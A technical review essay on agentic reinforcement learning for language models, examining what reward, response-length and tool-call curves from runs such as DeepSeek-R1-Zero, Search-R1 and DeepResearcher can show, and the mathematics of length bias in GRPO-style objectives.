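# Reward curves, response length and tool-call counts as evidence of learning in agentic reinforcement learning

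## What training curves record

Agentic reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that take several steps. The model acts, a tool or other environment responds, and the cycle repeats until the task ends and a program scores the result. Training then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the older practice, in which an episode was one prompt and one response. Developers use agentic reinforcement learning to train models that search, write and run code, operate websites or handle customer requests.

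A training run can last hundreds of updates or more, and developers commonly follow it by plotting the mean reward, the response length and the number of tool calls. When all three rise together, as they did for stretches of the Search-R1 run described below, developers often conclude that the agent has learned to reason, search or use its tools. People drew a similar conclusion from the reward and length curves of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that used no tools. How well the curves support such a conclusion depends first on what the plotted numbers count.

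### One question, one search agent

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. One example in the paper asks for the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. A model they had trained by reinforcement learning without search guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston". The search-trained model wrote that it needed to identify the singer and issued a query about the perfume. The surrounding software then stopped the generation, ran the query and added the retrieved text, which named Britney Spears, to the model's context. The model searched for Spears's birthplace, read that it was McComb, Mississippi, ran a third search on McComb's location, and answered correctly.

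A trajectory, or rollout, is one complete attempt of this kind, including the model's text, its tool calls and the results returned. A turn is one stretch of model output followed by a reply from a tool, an environment or a user, so this trajectory has three turns and then a final answer. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it acts as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token or action.

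A simple program scored the final answer 1 if it exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result, so searching does not in itself raise or lower the score.

To learn from a question, the policy needs a baseline for comparison, such as its average reward over several attempts. A reward of 1 on a question the policy nearly always gets right is little reason to change the policy. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is the trajectory's reward minus the baseline. A positive advantage makes the trajectory's tokens more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

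Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older of the two algorithms common in this literature, usually gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which learns to predict the reward. This network is typically as large as the policy, as Zhang and colleagues explain. PPO also limits the size of each update. With Search-R1's setting, moving a token's probability in the direction the advantage favours stops improving the objective once the probability has changed by 20% from its value at sampling time.

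Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps that limit but drops the value model. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Jin and colleagues sampled five responses per question in their GRPO runs. If two of five attempts at the perfume question succeed, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each success has an advantage of about +1.2 and each failure about −0.8. If four of the five succeed later in training, each success has an advantage of only +0.5 and the one failure has −2. If all five succeed or all five fail, every advantage is zero. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SENTINEL*, a study of customer-service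 agents, that such a group gives the model no contrast between successes and failures from which to learn.

With only an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token that the model wrote in a trajectory the same advantage. In the example, Jin and colleagues observe that the model already had enough information after the second search, and they read the third as self-verification. They may be right, but the model's stated reason was that it needed to find out which city and state "McComb, Mississippi" is, which looks at least as much like confusion. Because the trajectory succeeded, GRPO would reinforce the third search as much as the second. More generally, Zhang and colleagues point out that rewarding the whole trajectory makes it hard to pinpoint which tool call helped.

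The model did not write the retrieved passages, and Jin and colleagues excluded their tokens from the training loss. Their 7-billion-parameter model had an average test score of 0.431 with this exclusion and 0.343 without it. The passages remain in the trajectory, however, and a program that measures its length may or may not count them.

### The three curves

At each update, the software collects a batch of trajectories and logs averages over it. Developers look at these averages partly because the training loss is a poor measure of progress. In *The post-training instrument cluster*, von Csefalvay notes that the GRPO loss can fall because a model has become worse. If all its answers are similarly mediocre, the advantages shrink, and so does the loss.

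Mean training reward is the average reward per trajectory in a batch. When each reward is 1 or 0, it equals the share of correct attempts. It is noisy because each batch has different questions and a limited number of attempts. At a success rate of 40%, the mean of 512 independent attempts has a standard error of about two percentage points.

Many runs do not use a plain 1 or 0 as the reward. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of one open-source training tool, defines the logged reward as a weighted sum over all the reward functions in use, so points for correct formatting, for example, can raise the curve even if accuracy does not improve. The reward in *SENTINEL* included partial credit and penalties. RLinf, another training library, divides the logged step-level reward by the length of the episode, according to its *Training Metrics*. If an agent began finishing its tasks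 in half as many steps, that number would double even if the agent completed no more tasks. RLinf recommends using the success rate instead.

Response length is the mean token count per trajectory, but implementations differ on whether they count text returned by tools. Hugging Face counts only non-tool tokens when the model uses tools, and NVIDIA's NeMo RL documentation defines the metric as the mean number of generated tokens per sample. Jin and colleagues attribute the later growth of their length curve to retrieved passages, so their measure evidently included them. verl's main length average includes aborted attempts, which have length zero, but its reward average leaves them out, according to *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language guide to the library's settings and metrics. A drop in the number of aborted attempts would therefore raise the average length even if the other responses did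 not change. Much of the research on length concerns single-turn mathematics, where the model writes the whole response and there is no tool text to count.

The third curve is the mean number of tool calls or turns per trajectory. verl logs both. A tool-call count includes useless calls, so repeating a failed query can raise it as much as a good first query does. A turn count depends on what is counted as a turn. In *Padding before batch post-process in agent-loop* (2025), a change to verl's code on GitHub, a comment defines the number of turns as "including user, assistant, tool". By that definition, the perfume trajectory has eight turns (one question, four stretches of model text and three search results), although the model searched only three times. walkinglabs' *B.4 Training Metrics Glossary*, a tutorial, advises developers to look for loops or failing tools when the maximum number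 of turns suddenly becomes very large.

### Training reward and held-out accuracy

All three curves usually describe attempts at the training tasks. Accuracy on held-out tasks, which the developers kept out of training, is a separate measurement. If the policy improves on its training questions by learning something peculiar to them, the training reward still rises. The two measurements can also differ because of how tokens are chosen. By default, verl samples each token from the model's probabilities during training but takes the most probable token during validation, so the averages may differ even on identical questions.

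Jin and colleagues report a case in which higher training reward did not bring higher test accuracy. They trained the same model by GRPO with groups of one, three and five responses. Larger groups brought faster progress and could reach higher training reward. But the model trained with groups of one averaged 0.410 on the test questions, against 0.350 for the model trained with groups of five, and did better on all seven test sets. These results compare separate runs, so they do not show test accuracy falling during any one run. Where a run collapsed, Jin and colleagues tested its last valid checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), so the scores may come from different stages of training. Still, someone choosing among these runs by training reward could have picked the one that did worst on the test questions.

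Held-out scores also need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues ran each checkpoint at least three times on test tasks that they had never used to generate training tasks. Plain GRPO raised the pass rate of their larger banking agent from 48.3% to 55.8% at the checkpoint with the highest pass rate. Picking the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate the result, although they selected checkpoints the same way for the methods they compared.

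### Two counting examples

Suppose a search agent writes 300 tokens per trajectory and each search returns 500 tokens of Wikipedia text, which was the cap on retrieved text in Search-R1. If the log counts all tokens, the recorded length is 300 + 500 = 800 with one search and 300 + 4 × 500 = 2,300 with four. The length nearly triples, but all of the increase is retrieved text, so it isn't evidence of more reasoning. The model still writes 300 tokens, presumably with less text around each search, and a log that counts only model-written tokens would stay flat.

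Mean response length can change even when the lengths of correct and wrong answers stay the same. Suppose correct answers average 500 tokens and wrong ones 1,500, perhaps because the model rambles when it can't solve the problem. If 80% of the answers are correct, the mean length is 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 1,500 = 700 tokens. If the correct share falls to 50%, the mean becomes 0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 1,500 = 1,000 tokens. The average response is over 40% longer only because the model fails more often. Conversely, a model that improves from 50% to 80% correct appears to have become more concise.

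The same arithmetic applies to tool calls. If successful trajectories contain three searches and failed ones contain one, a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60% raises the mean from 1.6 searches to 2.2. Separate curves for correct and incorrect attempts would expose the effect in both cases, but a change in the mix of tasks can still move each curve.

### From a rising number to a learned ability

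Anyone who concludes from a rising curve that an agent has learned to search is making at least five claims. Each needs its own evidence, and the earlier ones can be true even if the later ones are false.

1. The number rose. Suppose that the mean went from one search per trajectory to three. The log settles this, provided that its reader knows what the software counted and how much the average varies from batch to batch.

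2. The behaviour changed. The policy now searches on questions that it used to answer from memory. A higher average is not enough to establish this, because a different success rate or a different set of questions can produce one.

3. The behaviour causes the success. Trajectories with more searches may do better for some other reason, and the way to find out is to limit or withhold the searches and see whether accuracy drops. In the perfume example, taking away the second search would probably have cost the model its answer. Taking away the third probably would not.

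4. Training created the ability. The alternative is that the base model, meaning the pretrained model before instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, already searched well now and then, and training made it do so more often. There is some reason to take this alternative seriously from the start. With outcome rewards of 1 or 0, GRPO can reinforce a successful trajectory only after the policy has produced one. That does not exclude new abilities, which might build up over many small updates, but it does mean that a comparison with the starting model is needed.

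5. The ability transfers to new tasks. Jin and colleagues trained on two collections of questions and tested on those two and five others, which is better evidence than a training curve. All seven tests used the same search engine and the same copy of Wikipedia, however, so good scores on them leave open how the agent would fare with a different tool.

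## Published training runs and the conclusions drawn from them

The best-known response-length curve comes from the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base with GRPO on mathematics, programming and logic problems, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to placing the reasoning and answer inside the required tags, and it included no term for length.

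### Longer answers in mathematics

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) plots accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, rising from 15.6% to 77.9%. A second plot shows mean response length rising over the 10,400 training steps. The paper calls this length "thinking time" and describes its growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". It claims that the longer thinking fostered reflection and the exploration of alternative solutions, which improved the results. As further evidence, it cites a sudden increase in the word "wait" during training, although the base model may already have written such phrases.

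The training settings in the same paper do not fit the word "solely". DeepSeek cut responses off at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit, and it attributes the jump in accuracy and length at that step to this change. The higher limit probably had this effect because a response that reaches the limit is usually cut off before it gives an answer and earns no reward, so raising the limit makes some responses longer and lets some of them succeed. This does not explain the growth over the first 8,200 steps, when the limit was fixed.

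DeepSeek plotted accuracy on AIME but response length on the training set, so the two plots cannot show whether the longer responses were the correct ones. That would require comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers to the same problem.

Even the size of the gain depends on which scores are compared. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, quoted DeepSeek's AIME score for R1-Zero as 71%, against about 40% for DeepSeek V3. That is a gain of about 31 points, compared with 62 in the revised paper. The 71% presumably comes from an earlier checkpoint or a different evaluation, and the 40% is probably the score of the instruction-tuned version of V3.

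The phrase "thinking time" has also drawn criticism. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek toned down its human-like descriptions after peer review, but the phrase is still in the revised text. In Science News's *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said that people had overly anthropomorphized the model's outputs to imply that it was thinking. The software counts tokens, and a model can produce many of them by repeating itself.

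Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, often went back over ways of framing a problem that it had already considered, a habit they call rumination. For each mathematics problem, accuracy was highest within a certain range of reasoning lengths and substantially lower beyond it. Longer responses are therefore not generally better. This finding is compatible with R1-Zero's curves, since an increase in average length can be useful even when many individual responses are too long.

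*MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a 456-billion-parameter model from another Chinese company, MiniMax, draws a stronger conclusion from response length. It improves on DeepSeek's plots by showing accuracy and length on the same tests. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 68% to 80%, a gain of between three and four problems out of 30, and average response lengths on AIME and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, passed 20,000 tokens. The paper calls the correlation between accuracy and length strong and takes it as a reason to scale up reinforcement learning so that models reason at greater length.

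Parts of the training could have lengthened the responses whether or not the extra text was useful. Before reinforcement learning, MiniMax fine-tuned the model on long examples of reflective reasoning. During reinforcement learning, it raised the output limit in stages from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, and it decided when to do so partly by checking whether the longest 1% of responses were close to the current limit. Longer responses therefore helped trigger higher limits, which allowed responses to grow further.

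Some of the reward may also have directly encouraged longer outputs. For tasks that a simple program could not check, MiniMax used other language models as judges, and these favored longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Attempts to remove this bias before training often failed, so MiniMax watched for it during training and recalibrated the judges when length grew without better results.

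Wrong answers also grew longer much faster than correct ones, and late in each stage the ends of long responses could become garbled. MiniMax attributes this to the way GRPO normalises advantages, combined with its own choice of loss aggregation (the rule for averaging the loss over tokens and responses).

Responses did not always grow longer, and whether they did depended partly on a detail of the optimiser. In MiniMax's first experiments with this architecture, GRPO failed to produce long reasoning. The company traced the failure to GRPO's limit on probability changes, which excluded rare words such as "However" and "Wait" from later updates, and wrote a new algorithm that did not exclude them.

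MiniMax released two models, one from the 40,000-token stage and one from the end of training. The later model scored higher on AIME 2024 (86.0% against 83.3%) and about the same on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software (56.0% against 55.6%). On TAU-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers by calling tools, it did better on the airline tasks (62.0% against 60.0%) and worse on the retail tasks (63.5% against 67.8%). The later model had also trained for longer and on harder problems, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length. They give little reason to expect that any benefit of longer responses in mathematics will extend to tool use.

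### Agents that search

In training Search-R1, the search agent from the previous section, reward rose while responses first shortened and then lengthened. In the run they analyse most closely, Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model with PPO. For about the first 100 steps, responses became much shorter and reward rose slightly. They think the model was dropping filler words and adapting to the task. After that, retrieved passages lengthened the responses, reward and the number of searches increased, and length eventually levelled off. Readers could draw opposite conclusions about whether brevity helps, depending on which phase they saw.

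The search curve shows that the model came to use its tool more often, but the model did not have to discover the tool. The prompt included instructions for calling the search engine and a statement that the model could search any number of times. If the model neither searched nor answered, the software inserted a sentence stating that its action was wrong and that it should rethink. The curve includes only valid searches, so part of the rise could come from the model learning to write the call correctly.

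In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) moved this kind of training from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to the live web. They trained a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model with GRPO and allowed up to 10 tool calls per question. The reward was −1 if the format was wrong and otherwise the F1 score, which measures word overlap between the answer and the reference answer. F1 rose from 0.375 to about 0.55.

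Their plots of turns and length have separate lines for questions that need one, two, three or four steps of reasoning. This is better than a single average, which could rise simply because the mix of questions shifted towards harder ones. Turns increased in all four groups. After 34 training steps, turns were still increasing for the four-step questions but not for the others. Length kept growing in every group.

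Zheng and colleagues interpret the growth in length as the model expanding its reasoning with double-checks, refinements and plans. If length is still rising after the number of turns has stopped, turns must be getting longer, but the extra text need not come from the model. One search call could carry several queries, and a second model read web pages and returned notes of varying length. It is unclear from the description of the plot whether the plotted length includes tool output. If it does, longer tool results could explain some of the growth. The paper's four examples of planning and cross-checking were selected, so they show that the trained agent can behave in these ways but not that it does so more often than before.

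The choice of questions also affects how to interpret the rising number of turns. Zheng and colleagues sampled ten answers to each candidate question from the starting model, without search, and discarded the question if any answer was right. Nearly every remaining question therefore required a search. More searching is desirable in such a run, but the agent has little chance to learn when a search is unnecessary.

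Search agents differ so much in design that their curves are hard to compare. In *Beyond the limitation of a single query* by Zhao, Yu and Xu (2025), the agent sends several versions of a query in one call, and a separate model condenses the results before the agent sees them. Such an agent could look up more than Search-R1 while making fewer calls and producing a shorter trajectory.

### Agents that write code

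*TORL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) trained base models that already specialised in mathematics to solve problems with a Python interpreter, using a prompt that asked them to combine reasoning with programs. Over the first 100 steps, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80%. The share of executed code that ran without errors also rose, and it was higher in correct responses than in incorrect ones. The paper concludes that the model learned on its own to use the tool effectively. However, the model already wrote code in 40% of its responses at the start of training, so it did not learn to do so from the reward.

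By default, the software in this run executed only one piece of code per response and ignored the rest, so the number of executed calls per response could never exceed one. Li and colleagues also report that a growing share of the code was executed, and they take this as a sign that the model was cutting back on ineffective code. Because of this limit, the model may instead have stopped writing a second program that would not be run. The share of code written before the final answer also rose, which is more useful evidence because code written after the answer cannot have contributed to it.

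*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) describes a similar method, ZeroTIR, which starts from general-purpose base models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of responses with code dipped, then rose well above its starting level. The paper suggests that the models had trouble generating code at first and only later learned that it was useful. The number of correct answers involving code rose sharply along with the reward.

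Some runs allowed up to 20 calls per problem, but the average often settled between one and two, and over 90% of the correct responses that used code made exactly one call. If the average is well above one, the extra calls must come mostly from wrong answers or from a few responses with many calls. A developer who treated a higher call count as progress would then largely be counting failures. The paper attributes the low counts to poor early code, which meant that attempts with several calls earned little reward and the models settled on one good call. This is plausible, and a plot of early rewards by number of calls would test it.

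The paper gives no formula for the law in its title and leaves the mathematical form to future work. Its abstract reports strong positive correlations between training steps and each of code use, response length and accuracy. Its discussion of the curves is more cautious, saying that length, which here includes code and its output, generally grew but "does not perfectly mirror reward improvements across all settings".

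### A falling reward that accompanied progress

The runs described above drew their training tasks from fixed collections, except that MiniMax changed its mix. In *Search Self-play* by Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), the tasks change because one model both writes and solves them. As proposer, it starts from a known answer, searches for facts about it and writes a question. As solver, it tries to answer that question with up to 10 rounds of search. The solver earns reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns reward when the solver fails.

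When Lu and colleagues trained only the solver and kept the proposer fixed, the solver's reward climbed quickly to about 0.9, but its accuracy on two held-out sets of questions rose and then fell. They conclude that the solver had mastered the proposer's questions and begun to overfit. When they trained both, the solver's reward rose and later dipped slightly, while held-out accuracy kept improving. Average accuracy over seven test sets was 41.5% before training, 44.2% after solver-only training and 49.5% after full self-play. As with the group sizes in Search-R1, training reward was a poor guide to which model was better.

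Lu and colleagues call the dip "crucial evidence" that the proposer had learned to write harder questions, but the dip alone doesn't show this, because the solver's reward would also fall if the solver got worse or the questions became unanswerable. Unanswerable questions are a real possibility because they raise the proposer's reward. After reading about five people, for example, the proposer could ask who was born earliest, which is easy to answer from the five biographies but hopeless with the whole web to search. Lu and colleagues screened for such questions by checking that the solver could answer correctly from the proposer's search results mixed with unrelated documents. The main support for their interpretation is the rise in held-out accuracy. A more direct test would be to give an old copy of the solver both early and late questions.

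In such a run, the average number of tool calls levels off as more trajectories reach the limit of 10 search rounds, even if the agent would have gone on searching. A flat curve can therefore mean either that the agent has settled on a number of searches or that the software is stopping it.

### The runs side by side

| Run | Starting model and task | Reward or accuracy | Response length | Tool calls | Tool output in length? |
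|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, *DeepSeek-R1* | DeepSeek-V3-Base; mathematics, code, logic | AIME 2024 up from 15.6% to 77.9% | Up, with a jump when the limit doubled | None | No tools |
| MiniMax-M1, *MiniMax-M1* | MiniMax-Text-01 after more pretraining and fine-tuning; mixed tasks | AIME 2024 up from 68% to 80% | Up, to more than 20,000 tokens | Not part of these plots | No tools on the plotted tests |
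| Search-R1, Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base; questions with Wikipedia search | Up slightly, then strongly | Down for about 100 steps, then up, then level | Up | Yes |
| DeepResearcher, Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; questions with web search | F1 up from 0.375 to about 0.55 | Up | Up, limit of 10 | Unclear |
| ZeroTIR, *Agent RL Scaling Law* | Qwen2.5 base models; mathematics with Python | Up | Generally up | Share of responses using code down, then up; often one to two calls on average | Yes |
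| Search Self-play, both roles trained, Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the comparison above; questions with Wikipedia search | Reward up, then slightly down; held-out accuracy up | Limit of 8,192 tokens | Limit of 10 rounds | Unclear |

### What a single run can establish

Behaviour clearly changed in these runs. The share of responses with code doubled in the run by Li and colleagues, and the agent in *DeepResearcher* took more turns on questions of the same difficulty. R1-Zero also became much better at AIME problems, and the gain is far too large to be noise.

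The curves also show two quantities moving together, but this is weak evidence of a connection, because any two quantities that rise steadily over the same training run will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. An abrupt change at a known step is more informative. The clearest example here is the jump in R1-Zero's curves at step 8,200, which shows that the length limit had been holding the model back.

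Longer reasoning may have made R1-Zero more accurate, or training may have improved its mathematics and lengthened its responses independently. The accuracy and response-length curves would look the same in either case, so they don't establish that longer reasoning caused the improvement.

The models' abilities came from very different starting points. MiniMax's model had already learned from long reasoning examples, Search-R1's prompt described the search tool, and the models in *TORL* wrote code from the beginning.

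Some of these papers also tested transfer. Zheng and colleagues tested their agent on three sets of questions not used in training. On Bamboogle, the one whose answers lie partly outside Wikipedia, a language-model judge marked 72.8% of the agent's answers correct, compared with 57.6% for a version of Search-R1. We cannot credit training with the whole difference, because their agent searched the web and Search-R1 searched a local copy of Wikipedia. ARC Prize reports that R1-Zero scored 14% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but this is also weak evidence of transfer without the starting model's score.

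Another run with the same settings might also have gone differently. Papers seldom publish repeats of a run with other random seeds, and the captions of the training plots discussed here mention none. The comparison of PPO and GRPO by Jin and colleagues shows why repeats matter. They found that the two algorithms reached similar final training rewards. On the test questions, GRPO scored about 0.01 higher for three of the four models they tried, but PPO scored about 0.08 higher for the 7-billion-parameter base model. The reversal could be a real interaction between algorithm and model, or one unlucky run.

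Failed runs seldom appear in print. Most of those that do are used to support a remedy, as with MiniMax's account of garbled text or the solver-only run of Lu and colleagues. Runs in which responses grew longer while accuracy stayed flat would be the most useful evidence against treating length as a sign of progress, but developers have little reason to write them up.

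## Mathematical analyses of why responses lengthen

Response length can rise because longer answers succeed more often, or because of how the training algorithm weights tokens, whether or not the extra text is useful. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed the second explanation in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, two months after DeepSeek released R1-Zero. They claimed only that the growth in length "may also be attributed" to a bias in the GRPO objective. Nearly all the work that followed concerns single-turn mathematics.

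### The division by length

GRPO maximises the following quantity, averaged over questions and sampled responses:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

G is the number of responses to a question, |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and Aᵢ is the response's advantage. ρᵢₜ is token t's current probability divided by its probability at sampling time. The min and clip terms enforce the limit on probability changes, so ε = 0.2 corresponds to the 20% limit in Search-R1.

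At the first update after sampling, every ratio equals 1 and the limit has no effect, so each token in response i has a weight of Aᵢ/(G|oᵢ|). This weight is positive for a correct response and negative for a wrong one, and in both cases it is closer to zero when the response is longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO favours shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) objects that a longer response has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor. A response's total weight is indeed the same at any length, but the weight per token still matters at the token where two responses diverge. Suppose two wrong answers begin identically, then one states its result and stops at 400 tokens while the other continues with "Wait" and runs to 1,600. The update pushes down the token that led to the short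 answer four times as hard as it does "Wait". Both tokens lose probability, but "Wait" gains relative to the other. The paper uses similar reasoning to show that GRPO usually reinforces the shorter of two correct answers more strongly.

### The division by the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues also identify a bias in the advantage, which comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The standard deviation is small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so dividing by it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions.

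GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards gives hard questions extra weight only in relative terms. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that for rewards of 1 or 0, the update from one question equals σ(s₊ − s₋), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and s₊ and s₋ are the average gradient directions of the correct and wrong answers. Without the division, the factor is σ² instead of σ. In a group of eight answers, σ is 0.33 when one is correct and 0.5 when four are correct. The hard question therefore has 66% of the evenly split question's factor under GRPO, and 44% without the division. An evenly split question has the largest factor in both cases.

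With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards also makes the algorithm maximise 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so a small gain on a question that the policy solves 5% of the time counts about 2.3 times as much as the same gain on a question that it solves half the time. Using measured success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of the training signal from problems with extreme success rates from 13.9% to 24.7%.

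The formula for this bias does not include response length, so any effect on length is indirect. Hard questions tend to get long answers, so giving those questions extra weight could increase the influence of long answers on the policy.

Removing the division can do harm. *GDPO* (2026) reports tool-calling experiments with separate rewards for correctness and format. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced the correct format 76% of the time when trained with the division and 0% of the time without it. Average accuracy was almost the same in both cases.

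### Removing both divisions

Liu and colleagues derive their alternative from the ordinary policy gradient, which is the direction that increases expected reward fastest. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. This gives

gradient = average of Σₜ (R − B) ∇ log π(oₜ)

where R is the response's reward, B is a baseline and π(oₜ) is the probability of token t given everything before it. Subtracting a baseline does not change the average. The probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1, so raising some must lower others, and the baseline's contributions cancel.

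If B is the group's mean reward, the advantage is R minus that mean. Neither the response's length nor the standard deviation appears in the derivation, so Liu and colleagues delete both divisions and call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". In the code, they divide by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of the response's length.

The group mean includes the response's own reward, although the derivation requires a baseline that does not depend on the response. Bay and Yearick show that this only multiplies the advantage by (G − 1)/G, compared with a baseline computed from the other responses. A slightly higher learning rate compensates for this scaling.

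The length bias also occurs in PPO implementations. The published PPO formula sums over tokens without dividing by response length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, including verl and OpenRLHF. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and dividing by it is harmless. Of the projects that had reproduced R1-Zero's growth in length with PPO, two used code with the same division, so their results do not rule it out as a cause.

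### Four answers under three rules

A small example shows how much loss aggregation matters. Suppose a policy gives two correct answers to a question, with 200 and 400 tokens, and two wrong answers, with 400 and 1,600 tokens. Half the answers are correct, so GRPO's advantages are exactly +1 for the correct answers and −1 for the wrong ones.

GRPO's per-response averaging gives tokens in the four answers weights of 1/200, 1/400, −1/400 and −1/1,600, before multiplying by a common factor of 1/4. Each answer has the same total weight in absolute value, so the correct and wrong answers balance. But a token in the longer wrong answer has a quarter of the weight of a token in the shorter one.

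DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, averages over all 2,600 tokens together. Every token therefore has a weight of 1/2,600 in magnitude, and tokens in the long wrong answer are no longer weighted less because of its length. The wrong answers contain 2,000 of the tokens, so they now carry 2,000/2,600, or 77%, of the total weight.

Dr. GRPO's constant divisor keeps that 77%. Its advantage over token averaging is that each token's weight does not depend on how long the answers are. If all four answers doubled in length, token averaging would halve each token's weight.

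A constant divisor makes updates noisier. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, sampled 128 answers to one mathematics question and found that the random variation in an answer's gradient grew in proportion to its length. Assuming this proportionality, their formulas put the noise relative to the size of the update about 31% higher in this example under token averaging or a constant divisor than under per-response averaging. The calculation also assumes that an answer's expected gradient does not depend on its length. This leaves out the possibility that a model learns different things from long and short answers, which is central to the argument about length bias.

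### The reply on token averaging

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, argue that token averaging has a bias of its own, which they call sign-length coupling. When they rearrange the token-averaged objective for rewards of 1 or 0, it is proportional to

T₊ δ₊ − T₋ δ₋

where T₊ and T₋ are the mean lengths of the correct and wrong answers, and δ₊ and δ₋ are the average token terms on each side. In the example, T₊ is 300 and T₋ is 1,000, so the wrong side has more than three times the weight of the correct side. If the correct answers were longer, the imbalance would go the other way.

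One proposal is to average the tokens of correct answers and of wrong answers separately, then combine the two averages, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. This restores the balance between correct and wrong answers without discounting longer wrong answers relative to shorter ones.

| Rule | Correct, 200 tokens | Correct, 400 tokens | Wrong, 400 tokens | Wrong, 1,600 tokens | Wrong answers' share of weight |
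|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response averaging (GRPO) | 1/800 | 1/1,600 | −1/1,600 | −1/6,400 | 50% |
| Token averaging (DAPO) | 1/2,600 | 1/2,600 | −1/2,600 | −1/2,600 | 77% |
| Constant divisor of 2,000 (Dr. GRPO) | 1/8,000 | 1/8,000 | −1/8,000 | −1/8,000 | 77% |
| Separate averages (Huang and colleagues) | 1/1,200 | 1/1,200 | −1/4,000 | −1/4,000 | 50% |

*Weight of each token, including the factor of 1/4 where it applies.*

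"Bias" has a different meaning in this argument. The policy gradient sums over tokens, so when wrong answers are longer, their tokens should make up more of the sum. The 77% share follows from the derivation of Dr. GRPO, and a rule that forces the two sides to be equal departs from that derivation. Separate averages therefore have to be justified by stability and results.

As evidence, Huang and colleagues show that the loss drifted far above zero under token averaging but stayed near zero under the other two rules. Arithmetic alone would produce this difference. In the example, the token-averaged loss at the first update is (2,000 − 600)/2,600, or 0.54, and the per-response loss is exactly 0. The drift confirms that wrong answers were longer, but it does not show that training was going wrong.

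Their accuracy results are more informative. Token averaging generally did better than per-response averaging on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose response lengths varied a lot. Per-response averaging did better on Qwen3-1.7B, which had a larger gap between the lengths of wrong and correct answers. Separate averages had the best final accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and training set, though sometimes by tiny margins, such as 46.4% against 46.1%. Huang and colleagues also give token averaging as verl's default, so a run labelled "GRPO" may not divide by each response's length.

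### Negative rewards in PPO

Fatemi and colleagues have a separate explanation for growth under PPO, which starts from the way PPO passes a final reward back to earlier tokens. The value model estimates the reward to come at each token, written V(sₜ). If later rewards count in full (a discount factor of 1), the error in its prediction at token t is

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and the token's advantage adds up the errors from there to the end, shrinking each by a factor λ for every token of distance:

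Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Developers often set λ to 0.95. A token 100 places before the end then receives less than 1% of the final error.

The argument assumes that the only reward, r, is nonzero and arrives at the last token. It also assumes that the value V is zero once the response has ended and, before that, changes by at most a small amount ε from one token to the next. The final error, R = r − V(s_{T−1}), must have the same sign as r, and the software must average the loss over the response's T tokens.

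The last token's advantage includes R in full, the one before it includes λR, the one before that λ²R, and so on. For a long response these add up to about R/(1 − λ). Dividing by T, and reversing the sign because the software minimises the loss, gives

average loss ≈ −R / (T(1 − λ))

with an error of at most about ε/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.95 and R is −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. A long failure therefore has a lower loss than a short one. If R is positive, the signs reverse and short successes have the lowest loss. If λ is 1, every token receives R in full and the average no longer depends on length, although errors in the value estimates can then build up as responses grow.

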